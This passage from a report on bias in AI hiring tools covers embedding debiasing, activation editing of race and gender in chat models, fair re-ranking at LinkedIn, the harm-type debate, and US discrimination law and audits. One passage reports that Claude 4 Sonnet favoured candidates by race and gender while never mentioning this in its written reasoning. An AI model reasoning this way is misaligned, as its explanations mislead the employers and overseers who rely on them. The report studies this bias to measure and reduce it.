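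Neutralising therefore reduces one measurable form of representational harm, the direct link between a job and a gender, but there is little evidence that it reduces allocational harm. When Steed and colleagues removed the gender part of RoBERTa's vectors, the fine-tuned classifier still recognised male surgeons more often than female ones. The method is also hard to apply to current text embedding models because a word has no single fixed vector in them.

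### Editing race and gender inside a chat model

The easiest remedy for a chat model is an instruction not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests four such instructions. In simple tests, the models showed little racial or gender bias. The gaps mentioned earlier, of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, appeared only when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

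Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. It changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or gender changed, but never mentioned either in its written reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model calculates inside each of its layers as it reads a text. They did this in four open models in four steps:

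1. They ran texts about White and Black people, and about men and women, through the model and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, adjusted for how much each number normally varies, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a race direction and a gender direction, each written *u* below.
3. They found the midpoint *b* between the two groups' average positions along each direction.
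4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation *v* to that midpoint: *v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

Suppose one group averages 3 along the race direction and the other averages 1. The midpoint is 2, so activations at 2.7 and 1.2 both move to 2. The neutralising method used on word vectors would set the value to zero instead. Karvonen and Marks also tried setting it to zero, but one family of models, Google's Gemma 3, then stopped giving usable answers.

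The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, with Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, compared with Georgetown and Emory. The researchers had found the race direction using synthetic texts that didn't use colleges to signal race, so the edit evidently changed a more general representation of race than the one tied to names.

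The side effects were mostly small. Where the models had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, by 1.1 points for a third and by 3.7 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model.

This is the best evidence here that an internal representation can cause unequal hiring decisions. When the researchers changed only the model's representation of race and gender, keeping the résumé and instructions the same, most of the gap disappeared.

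But the experiment changed how the model represented a person's group, not what it associated with that group. The gaps also favoured Black and female candidates, so common negative stereotypes about those groups don't explain them. Karvonen and Marks say that an edited model might still connect nursing with caregiving, and caregiving with women. Their method therefore repairs allocational harm but may leave representational harm in place. To use it, an employer also needs the model's activations, which companies that sell online access to a model rarely provide.

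### Re-ranking to a target mix

Developers can also re-rank the finished list without changing the text or the model. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn did this for its recruiter search. For each search, the target was the share of men and women among all the candidates who met the recruiter's criteria. If 40% of those candidates were women, about 40% of the top 10, the top 25 and any other number of top results should be women.

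Among the first *k* places, a group with target share *p* should have at least *p* × *k* people, rounded down, and at most *p* × *k*, rounded up. The algorithm fills the list from the top:

1. If any group is about to fall below its minimum, take the highest-scoring remaining person from such a group.
2. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring remaining person from any group that has not reached its maximum.

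*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) illustrates this with three men and three women applying for a software job. Each person's score is the share of employers who would find them relevant, and the target is half women. The last column estimates how much attention each place in the list gets, using the formula 1/log₂(1 + place).

| Place | Ranked by score | Re-ranked | Exposure |
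|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.80 | Man, 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man, 0.79 | Woman, 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man, 0.78 | Man, 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman, 0.77 | Woman, 0.76 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman, 0.76 | Man, 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman, 0.75 | Woman, 0.75 | 0.36 |

An employer interviewing the first two people would see two men from the first list, and a man and a woman from the second. The women's scores are only 0.03 lower on average, and Singh and Joachims point out that this difference could come from 3% of employers being biased against women.

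LinkedIn tested the algorithm for three weeks in 2018 on half of its hundreds of thousands of recruiter accounts. The share of searches with a representative list rose from 33% to 95%. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before, and candidates accepted about as many, so LinkedIn introduced the algorithm for all recruiters. The published results do not show whether women received more of the messages or more of the jobs.

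Re-ranking partly repairs both harms. More women appear in the part of the list that recruiters read, and their share of it is no longer lower than their share of qualified candidates. But if only 20% of qualified candidates are women, recruiters still see mostly men and may still conclude that the job belongs to men.

The algorithm also keeps the original order within each group, so if a tool penalises women who use feminine job titles, re-ranking will promote the women who don't. Correcting only for gender could leave Black men at the bottom, as they were in the tests by Wilson and Caliskan. A developer could set targets for combinations of race and gender, but Geyik and colleagues show that their simple algorithm can miss its targets with four or more groups. They offer a more complicated one that always meets the minimums.

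### Sharing exposure

Equal numbers of men and women don't guarantee equal attention. In the list ranked by score, the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, which is 45% less. (Singh and Joachims put the difference at 30%, but their formula gives 45%.) Re-ranking changes the averages to 0.63 and 0.47, which still leaves the women with 25% less because a man is ranked first.

No single order of these six people gives both groups exactly the same exposure, but a mixture of orders can. If the system shows half of the employers the re-ranked list and the other half a version with a woman first, both groups have an average exposure of 0.55. Singh and Joachims's general method calculates how likely each applicant should be to appear in each place, making the rankings as useful as the fairness rule allows. It then turns those probabilities into a set of ordinary lists and picks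 one at random for each search. In a nearly identical example, equal exposure lowered a standard measure of the list's usefulness by only 0.4%.

The loss in ranking quality was small because the applicants were almost equally suitable. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the equal-exposure rule would produce the same mixture of lists, and about every second person listed would be unsuitable. A different rule makes exposure proportional to each group's average score. With the scores in the table, the women would get 96% as much exposure as the men. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) notes that some definitions of fair exposure take merit into account in this way, while others deliberately leave it out.

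Random lists are fair only on average. That may be enough for freelancers who appear in hundreds of searches. But an applicant for one job appears in only one list, and the list that puts her group first may go to another employer.

### Whether people choose differently from a fairer list

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested how LinkedIn's algorithm affects people's choices. They asked 1,079 online participants to act as employers and choose four people, in order of preference, from lists of ten. The profiles came from the freelance site TaskRabbit, and each list included three women. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's order, some a random order and some a re-ranked one. The table shows women's share of the choices.

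| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit | First choice: random | First choice: re-ranked | All four: TaskRabbit | All four: random | All four: re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving help | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Re-ranking had a large effect on who was chosen first but only a small one on who was among the four chosen. An employer with one vacancy might therefore be more likely to hire a woman, while one who interviews four people might interview hardly any more women than before. Random order achieved at least half of the gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came from undoing TaskRabbit's order. The researchers had deliberately chosen lists in which most of the women ranked low.

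Re-ranking had the greatest effect when the women's profiles resembled the men's. The effect was weaker when the women had completed far fewer tasks, and when participants were already choosing women about as often as men. All ten candidates fitted on one screen, so the experiment may understate what re-ranking does in a long list that recruiters never finish reading. However, the participants were not real employers and did not actually hire anyone.

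In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied the gender mix of candidates rather than their order. More than 4,900 participants each saw eight fictional professionals, with men's and women's names assigned at random, and picked four to recommend to a friend. When half of the eight were women, participants showed no significant gender preference in 10 of 14 occupations, including plumber, software engineer and orthopaedic surgeon.

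Changing the share of women on the list did not remove preferences in the other four occupations. Participants chose women 60% of the time for obstetrician-gynaecologists and 58% for nannies, but only 47% for urologists and 45% for dermatologists. Only about 100 participants saw each version of a list, so the study could have missed small preferences in the other ten occupations.

A balanced list can therefore prevent an imbalance among the candidates from affecting who is chosen, but it does not stop people from preferring one gender for some jobs. It also requires enough candidates of each gender. Only 3.5% of plumbers in the study's employment data were women, so few employers could fill half of a real list with women.

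### Is re-ranking itself unequal treatment?

In the re-ranked list above, a man with a score of 0.79 comes below a woman with 0.77 because of his gender. If he loses an interview as a result, he could reasonably complain of the same kind of discrimination that the system was supposed to stop against women.

LinkedIn researchers Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) take this objection seriously in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*. They imagine a search that returns 80 men and 20 women when 20% of the qualified people are women. Raising the women's share above 20% would mean treating candidates differently by gender, which they consider incompatible with equal treatment. They require the scoring model only to provide equal treatment, meaning that men and women with the same score should be equally likely to be qualified.

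They also acknowledge that equal treatment can preserve existing inequality, and may even harm groups that are already behind, because it takes the pool of qualified people as given. LinkedIn therefore pursues fairer outcomes separately, through what it calls product equity. This includes re-ranking lists to match the qualified pool, and measures that lower nobody's rank, such as telling recruiters that women are under-represented in their search and suggesting other relevant skills to search for.

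Separating the two makes it clear who is responsible for each decision, but it doesn't answer the objection of the man who scored 0.79. A better answer depends on whether the scores are accurate. If a paired-résumé test shows that the tool gives women 0.03 less than equally qualified men, the woman with 0.77 should have had 0.80, and re-ranking corrects her position. If the scores are accurate, the employer is giving up a little relevance and some equality between individuals for a more representative list, and has to justify that choice.

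To correct a biased model at LinkedIn, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues first look for the cause of the gap between groups, then try remedies that don't use group membership, such as better training data. They use group membership only as a last resort, when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. The law also limits when employers may use group membership.

The remedies also conflict in practice, because scrubbing keeps gender out of the system while re-ranking requires everyone's gender. An employer who wants both has to store that information separately from the résumés, and some candidates will decline to give it. LinkedIn began asking its members to report their own demographic information for this kind of work, and its researchers name the lack of accurate data on group membership as one of the main obstacles.

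## How researchers and developers have used the distinction to judge whether a bias matters

A developer who finds a stereotype in a hiring tool has to decide whether to spend time on it. Some researchers would ask whether it causes any candidate to lose an interview, which would be an allocational harm. Others regard the stereotype itself as a representational harm, even if nobody loses an interview. Which harm researchers are concerned with affects what they should measure, but many have justified their work by lost jobs while measuring only stereotypes.

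### The reasons given in 146 papers

Blodgett and colleagues surveyed papers that appeared before May 2020 on bias in written-language systems. They sorted each paper twice, once by its reason for studying bias and once by what it proposed to measure or reduce. The table leaves out 20 surveys and frameworks, and a paper can count in more than one row.

| Category | Papers giving it as a reason | Papers proposing a technique for it |
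|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or no reason | 23 | 0 |

Many more papers gave allocational harm as a reason for their research than tried to measure or reduce it. But more papers proposed techniques to measure or reduce stereotyping than gave it as a reason, so at least eight must have studied stereotypes for some other reason.

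For some papers, that reason was the imagined effect on résumé filtering mentioned earlier. This argument was especially common in papers on embeddings, a topic covered by 54 of the 146 papers. People don't read word vectors directly, so a researcher who wants to show that the stereotypes in them hurt people has to point to a system that uses them. In a 2019 paper quoted in the survey, Brunet and colleagues warned that using embeddings in translation "or as hiring aids, runs the serious risk of perpetuating problematic biases". They don't explain in that sentence how a hiring aid would use the embeddings or whom it would harm.

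About a third of the papers gave no moral reason why bias mattered. Some treated bias as a source of errors, for example when a translation system made more mistakes in sentences about women.

Researchers can reasonably study a cause without measuring its effects when others have already shown that it does harm. Chemists, for example, test drinking water for lead without counting the people it has made ill, because lead is known to be poisonous. In 2020 nobody had shown that biased word vectors cause harm in hiring.

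### What later surveys counted

Nobody seems to have repeated this count for newer papers, but two later surveys found similar problems.

*This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) examined 90 bias tests for language models from 77 papers. Sixty-one of the tests (68%) measured only the underlying model, not applications built on it. The papers often referred to applications vaguely, or assumed without proof that a model's bias passes into them. At the time, the researchers knew of no study that showed a clear relationship between bias in a model and bias in its applications for models that generate text. Bai and colleagues have since found a relationship between GPT-4's associations and its decisions, although their experiment made a link easier to find.

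For 22% of the tests, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues could not tell what a good model should do. One test had models fill in the country in "People who came from … are pirates" and counted favouring some countries as bias. But a model might favour Somalia over Austria simply because Austria has no coast. Tests about jobs have the same problem. One developer may want a model's link between women and nursing to match employment figures, while another may want no link. Many researchers choose no link without explaining why.

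Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, surveyed 189 papers from ten years of research. They found that 155 of them never defined bias except in technical terms, and that 94 of those appeared after Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to define it. (These figures are from the abstract, but a passage in the introduction gives 74 out of 136.) Of the 189 papers, 37 studied associations between gender and occupation, and only 20 recommended how to apply their findings in a real system.

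### Judging a bias by the decisions it may affect

One view is that a biased representation matters because it may lead to unfair decisions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* makes the stronger claim that allocational bias is "a direct consequence of representational bias". It cites psychological research on people as support, but that research can't show what happens inside a résumé search tool.

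The practical argument for this view is that many companies may build products on the same embedding model. If a developer can remove a harmful association from that model, applicants to all those companies could benefit before any applicant has lost an interview because of it.

People who try to foresee harms often reason this way too. *ECHO* (2025) presents a framework for anticipating harms from bias and applies it to a hiring system. People mostly associated the different types of bias with lost opportunities for applicants. These are expectations about a biased hiring tool, and its actual effects may differ.

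The main difficulty is that stereotype scores have often predicted selection poorly. Gaps in selection can come from rare names or feminine word endings instead of stereotypes about the job. A developer could therefore spend months lowering a tool's stereotype score without changing any shortlist. An employer who saw the better score might even conclude that the tool no longer needed testing.

Defenders can reply that a stereotype may affect hiring without changing a ranking. Experiments suggest that stereotyped pictures can influence whom people choose and that the wording of an advertisement can make a job less appealing to women. A score that predicts poorly on average may still predict well for some tools, such as one that matches short job titles.

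These replies give developers good reason to investigate a stereotype, but no reason to object to it if they find that it doesn't affect any decision, even indirectly.

### Judging a stereotype as harmful in itself

Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harms as harmful "in their own right" because language helps keep some groups above others. A label for a group marks who belongs to it and where the group ranks, and people's beliefs about a way of speaking often become beliefs about its speakers. In the United States, for example, portrayals of non-white people's language as deficient helped justify colonialism and still help justify racial inequality. A system that repeats such portrayals can help maintain that inequality even if it is never used to allocate jobs.

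*What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) gives a philosophical argument for a similar conclusion. Most research on fairness in machine learning assumes that a system is unfair when it distributes benefits or burdens unequally. This explains what is wrong when equally qualified women get fewer interviews, but not what is wrong when an image generator always draws chief executives as men, because the generator doesn't distribute jobs.

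Kong therefore adds relational equality, the idea that people should be able to relate to one another as equals. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who developed it, describes three kinds of hierarchy that prevent such equality. In a hierarchy of esteem, public stereotypes mark some groups as deserving respect and others contempt. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions give more weight to some groups' interests than to others'. In a hierarchy of domination, some people are subject to the unaccountable power of others.

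The pictures of male executives reinforce a hierarchy of esteem. Standing connects the two kinds of harm because an institution that routinely disregards a group's interests will often also give its members fewer opportunities. Kong concludes that fairness requires both kinds of equality.

Chien and Danks argue that an association between a group and something negative isn't always wrong, because it may describe the world correctly. For example, a model that links less education with lower creditworthiness might accurately describe the economy and could help governments design better policies. Removing the link could even do harm if lenders then approved people for loans without the support they needed.

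Kong replies that an accurate stereotype can still do harm. Even if most chief executives are men, a system that always shows them as men strengthens the expectation that powerful jobs belong to men. The older word vectors are also hard to defend as accurate, since the gender associations of occupations in the Google News vectors matched people's stereotypes better than they matched the workforce.

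The reply works well for pictures and text that people see. It is weaker for an association inside a vector, which can't create expectations in people who never encounter its effects. Kong also says that stereotyped images can discourage girls from pursuing a career. That would be an important harm, but this causal claim needs evidence.

### Whether someone's beliefs or behaviour must change

Researchers who accept that representational harm matters still disagree about where it occurs. Chien and Danks reviewed earlier definitions and found that most described observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or violence. Their own definition focuses instead on people's beliefs, feelings and attention. For instance, someone might stop considering nursing as a career without doing anything an observer would notice.

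They propose measuring such changes with established psychological questionnaires, including scales for social anxiety and for regret over a decision. Users are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire after every search, so researchers would often have to infer the changes from behaviour.

In one of Chien and Danks's examples, a system's effect on each person's likelihood of applying for a job may be too small to need fixing, yet add up to a serious loss for the group. If an advertisement lowered the chance of applying from 10% to 9% for each of 10,000 women, few of them would notice any difference in themselves, but the employer would lose about 100 applicants. A system may also badly discourage one person without visibly changing the group's figures, and Chien and Danks would still count that as a harm.

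For Corvi and colleagues, a harm doesn't require anyone's beliefs to change. They draw on the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, which separates a person's words, what the person does by saying them, and the results. The words "Can you pass the salt?" make a request, and the result may be that someone passes the salt. Similarly, if a chatbot writes that women make poor engineers, the sentence stereotypes women, and the results may include discouraged applicants. The immediate harm described earlier, reproducing a social ranking, counts as another result.

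Corvi and colleagues present their list of system behaviours as a complement to Chien and Danks's list of psychological effects. The two lists usually fit together, but they can lead to different judgements when a reader's beliefs stay the same. In the image-search experiment described earlier, pages showing mostly male wig-makers hardly changed participants' belief that wig-making was a man's job. Corvi and colleagues could still count similar text as entrenching a hierarchy. Chien and Danks would count it as a harm only if it affected readers in some other way, such as by distressing them.

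A developer can apply the speech-act approach by reading a sample of outputs, which takes much less work than studying users. The sample can show how often a system stereotypes people, but not how much harm the stereotyping does.

### Counting only harm measured in use

A stricter position would count a bias only after someone has measured the harm it causes when people use the system. Researchers rarely take this position outright, but some of their arguments support parts of it. Cyberey and colleagues object that many bias measures ignore the difference between a model's predictions and the decisions people make with them. They want measures of allocational harm to reflect how an employer or other user hands out limited places.

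*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to treat decisions differently from other outputs. Calling something biased means saying that it departs from a standard. For a hiring decision, that standard can come from the law or a principle of equal treatment, and an auditor can change the applicant's name to see whether the decision changes. A chatbot's short story includes no decision to audit, and people may disagree about what an unbiased story would be.

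Murray-Rust and colleagues would ask what position such outputs reflect and who is responsible for it. They do not conclude that the outputs are harmless, but someone who counts only biases that an auditor can check against an agreed standard might use their argument to dismiss the story.

The trouble with this position is that some harms are much easier to measure than others. Chien and Danks suggest this may be why researchers have neglected representational harms, which could be as serious as allocational harms or worse. Waiting for measurements from real use would also mean some applicants had to lose interviews before the bias counted.

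A reasonable version of the position can avoid the second problem by accepting evidence from trials. Before releasing a tool, a developer can use it to rank the same résumés under different names, apply an employer's cut-off and count who is selected. Developers can also test for representational harm by showing people the output and asking what they believe or whom they would hire.

An hour-long experiment can't show how years of stereotyped search results affect a recruiter. A developer who ignored every unmeasured effect would therefore tend to ignore the most gradual ones, even if they were large.

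### How DeepMind and Microsoft applied the distinction

Rauh, Mellor and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind wrote *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) to guide people who design benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They asked designers to specify whether a benchmark measures representational or allocational harm, and added a third category, capability fairness. A model has capability fairness if it performs equally well for different groups, or if any difference is justified.

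They added this category because benchmarks rarely measure what happens to people as a result of a model's text. Of the 17 benchmarks they classified, none directly measured the allocation of resources or opportunities. Ten measured representational harm and seven measured capability fairness, with one benchmark counted in both groups. The remaining benchmark, on truthfulness, fitted none of the categories.

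The classifier in *Bias in Bios* shows why the extra category is useful. It recognised female surgeons less often than male ones, which is clearly a gap in capability even if no recruiter ever uses the classifier.

Rauh and colleagues expect gaps in performance to lead to harm later, which resembles the assumption about résumé filtering that Blodgett and colleagues criticised. Their assumption is safer because a tool's failure to recognise a surgeon could lead more directly to her losing a job than a stereotyped word vector could, but the assumption still needs to be checked for each use.

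The guidance also separates outputs that are harmful individually from those harmful only in aggregate. A single slur is harmful. The sentence "He was a doctor" is harmless alone, but a model that makes nearly every doctor a man may be causing harm. A recruiter's search results are usually more like the second example. One page of men could reflect who was available, so a developer has to look at many searches to find a pattern.

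At Microsoft, researchers concentrated on defining representational harm more precisely. Katzman and colleagues, four of whom worked there, studied software that labels the contents of images. They described four harms that it can cause: stereotyping, demeaning or erasing social groups, and reifying them, which means treating social categories as natural and fixed. They also sorted existing ways of measuring fairness into five types:

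- looking for labels or pairings that are always unacceptable, such as an animal's name on a photograph of a Black person
- comparing how often different groups receive each label
- comparing accuracy between groups
- changing one feature of an image and seeing whether the labels change
- examining the model's internal representations

Each type of measurement could detect any of the four harms, so readers can't tell from the method alone which harm a researcher is trying to measure. In hiring, researchers mostly use paired-résumé tests to look for allocational harm, but if a chat model also describes the candidates, the same test could detect representational harm, such as the model calling one candidate "supportive" and the other "decisive".

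Katzman and colleagues warn that reducing one representational harm can conflict with reducing another. For instance, software that never labels people's gender avoids presenting gender as visible and fixed, but it also makes pictures of female engineers harder to find.

The 2025 taxonomy by Corvi and colleagues, also at Microsoft, breaks stereotyping, demeaning and erasure down into specific patterns, such as stating how members of a group should behave, portraying a group as unsuccessful and refusing to accommodate its needs. The taxonomy covers language that a system generates, so it could help an employer check a chat model's written assessments of candidates but would be of little use for a tool that produces only similarity scores.

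### What practitioners can use

For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on large language models. The interviews, held in the summer of 2024, asked whether research on measuring representational harms helps them in their work. Half worked for big technology companies, and the rest for start-ups, other large companies and a nonprofit.

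The practitioners knew of many public tests, but no more than two of them had used the same one. All 12 had rejected tests because the tests didn't suit the system they were evaluating. One, for example, needed to test workplace conversations but found that existing tests covered only conversations outside the workplace. Half were uneasy about using any public dataset, since developers may have trained their models on it.

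Some practitioners also found the scores hard to interpret. One described getting a number and then having to ask, "when will this number become problematic?" Allocational measures are easier to explain. A manager can understand an impact ratio of 0.6 without training, unlike a stereotype score of 0.6. Harvey and colleagues recommend that researchers publish typical scores for known datasets so that practitioners can tell whether their own scores are unusual, though someone would still have to decide whether a score was acceptable.

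Several practitioners said they often gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to reduce. Four reported limited incentives to measure representational harms, especially compared with other types such as quality-of-service harms. If this is common, companies may neglect representational harm even when their own researchers argue it matters in its own right.

The interviews can't show how common it is for practitioners to have trouble with public tests. Harvey and colleagues also emailed 73 practitioners they didn't know, and only one gave an interview. The researchers think the people who took part were probably more likely than others to have had such trouble.

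### A stereotyped embedding that changes no ranking

Suppose a developer finds that the word vectors in a résumé search tool associate engineering words more with men than with women. The developer removes this association and reruns every search from the past year, and every list comes out in the same order. Recruiters saw only these lists. Did the stereotype harm anyone?

People who judge a bias by its effect on decisions would say this bias did no harm through this tool, as would those who count only measured harm. The developer was right to worry about the stereotype, but the test has settled the matter for these searches. The developer would have reason to worry again if the company used the same vectors for something else, such as recommending jobs to applicants.

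Researchers who consider representational harm important in itself would disagree about whether it occurred here. Kong argues that stereotyping by a model is enough to establish a representational harm, which suggests that the vectors are harmful as they stand. Corvi and colleagues hold that harm comes from a system's output, which the stereotype didn't change here. Chien and Danks would look for a change in someone's beliefs or feelings, and the stereotype can't have caused one if nobody encountered it or its effects.

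*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) offers another way to defend the claim that the vectors are objectionable. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, it defines a harm as a setback to someone's interests and a wrong as unjust treatment. A company that lays someone off for good reasons harms that person without wronging them. Some wrongs may also not be harms, so a critic of the vectors could say that they wrong women even though they leave no woman worse off.

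It is hard, however, to see how a list of numbers that nobody reads and that affects no result could be unjust to anyone. The developer's conduct is a more convincing example of a wrong. A developer who knew about the stereotype and released the tool without testing it would have exposed women to an avoidable risk, which would be unfair to them even if, by luck, the stereotype did not change the rankings.

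The answer would change if the tool also used the vectors to suggest search terms, and offered "craftsman" to a recruiter who typed "engineer". The rankings could stay the same, but recruiters would now see the stereotype, and researchers could test whether it affected them.

The original lists might also cause a representational harm that doesn't come from the vectors. If the database has few women, recruiters will see mostly male engineers and may come to expect engineers to be men. Removing the male lean from the vectors wouldn't change who is listed, so the developer would have to recruit more women to the database or change how the tool presents candidates.

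## What discrimination law and required audits count as harm

Discrimination law in hiring mostly addresses allocational harm. Courts and auditors examine who lost an opportunity, why, and how the groups' selection rates compare. A stereotype in a tool's vectors has no legal consequence by itself, and a stereotype that recruiters see usually matters only if it helps explain a decision. The main exceptions are job advertisements, public statements about whom an employer will hire, and harassment at work.

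### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both disparate treatment, where an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of their group, and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule excludes one group more than another and the employer can't justify it. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is illegal unless the business needs it.

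The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants more often, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held that the absence of discriminatory intent did not save them. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a claim:

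1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less impact.

The disparate impact standard fits hiring software because an employer may not know that its tool ranks one group lower. A paired-résumé test looks more like evidence of disparate treatment, since only the name differs. But a test showing that the name changed the software's output doesn't show that anyone intended it to.

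US agencies have long used the four-fifths rule of thumb as a first test for disparate impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group rate, the agencies generally treat that as evidence of disparate impact. An employer who interviews 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women has an impact ratio of 0.21/0.30, or 0.7, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

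The rule works badly with small numbers. If ten men and ten women apply and the employer picks five men and three women, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. With 100,000 applicants, a ratio of 0.9 would pass the rule even though it could hardly be due to chance. The Guidelines allow for both problems by also considering statistical significance.

A tool can also pass under the rule while still responding to group membership. In the yes-or-no test described earlier, GPT-3.5's impact ratio for Black names was about 0.98, far above the rule's threshold, but the candidates differed only in their names.

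### Federal enforcement in 2026

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII against private employers. Its previous plan made AI in employment decisions a priority, and Brooks, DeGroff and Scroggins (2026) point out that this priority relied on disparate impact analysis. Its *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), dated 4 June, replaced that plan. The agency will no longer start or continue lawsuits based on disparate impact, and will drop the theory from its investigations as far as possible. As reasons, the EEOC gives its view that intentional discrimination is inherently more egregious, its limited resources, and a 2025 executive order against disparate impact.

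Five days later the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. It argued mainly that employers who fear liability for unequal results will adjust the results by race, which is itself discrimination. The opinion cites New Haven, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this violated Title VII.

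The same argument could be used against some of the repairs described earlier. The practices the EEOC says it may take action against include quotas, "aspirational goals" that work as quotas, and policies requiring a diverse slate of candidates. An employer who re-ranks a shortlist to bring its impact ratio above 0.8 could therefore face a disparate treatment claim from a candidate who moved down.

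The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intent. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Almost any résumé ranker that finds some suitable people could meet that standard. The applicant would then have to prove that an equally effective alternative exists. Malt's test of eleven embedding models suggests how an applicant might prove this, since the model that was best at finding suitable candidates also had little overall preference for either gender.

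Critics object that a focus on intent misses many of the ways software can go wrong. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the enforcement plan and pointed to "inherent biases" in AI hiring tools. The objection is strong for models like those Wilson and Caliskan tested, which ranked Black men's résumés lower without instructions to do so.

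The law that private applicants can use has changed much less than federal enforcement. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact. Littler's *EEOC Releases New National Enforcement Plan* adds that many state laws also recognise disparate impact claims. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so an agency can't remove it.

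However, an agency can withdraw its own guidelines. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) describes plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and their record-keeping rules, which were still in effect in July. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations.

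The record-keeping rules may matter more for hiring software than the four-fifths rule, because they are part of the legal basis on which employers collect applicants' race and gender. Anyone can calculate the ratio of two groups' selection rates without a federal guideline, as long as they know which group each applicant belongs to.

### New York City's required audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer or employment agency may use an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs in the city only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. A vendor can arrange the audit, but the employer remains responsible for making sure it is done.

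The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined figures are useful because results for gender alone can hide a penalty against Black men, as the embedding tests showed. The required audit does not cover age or disability.

If the tool selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If it gives them scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate instead:

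scoring rate = (people in the group who score above the median) / (people in the group)

impact ratio = (group's scoring rate) / (highest group's scoring rate)

The median is the middle score of everyone in the sample, so about half of all candidates count as successes. In the earlier example with 500 men and 500 women, the impact ratio at the median is 0.82, so the tool would satisfy the four-fifths rule. But if the recruiter interviews only the top tenth, the ratio is 0.64.

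In that example, the ratio at the median would have to be about 0.90 for the ratio in the top tenth to reach 0.80. A published median ratio of 0.85 could therefore look reassuring even if the employer interviewed women at well under four fifths of the men's rate. An auditor who knew the employer's usual cut-off could also report the ratio at that point, with almost no extra work.

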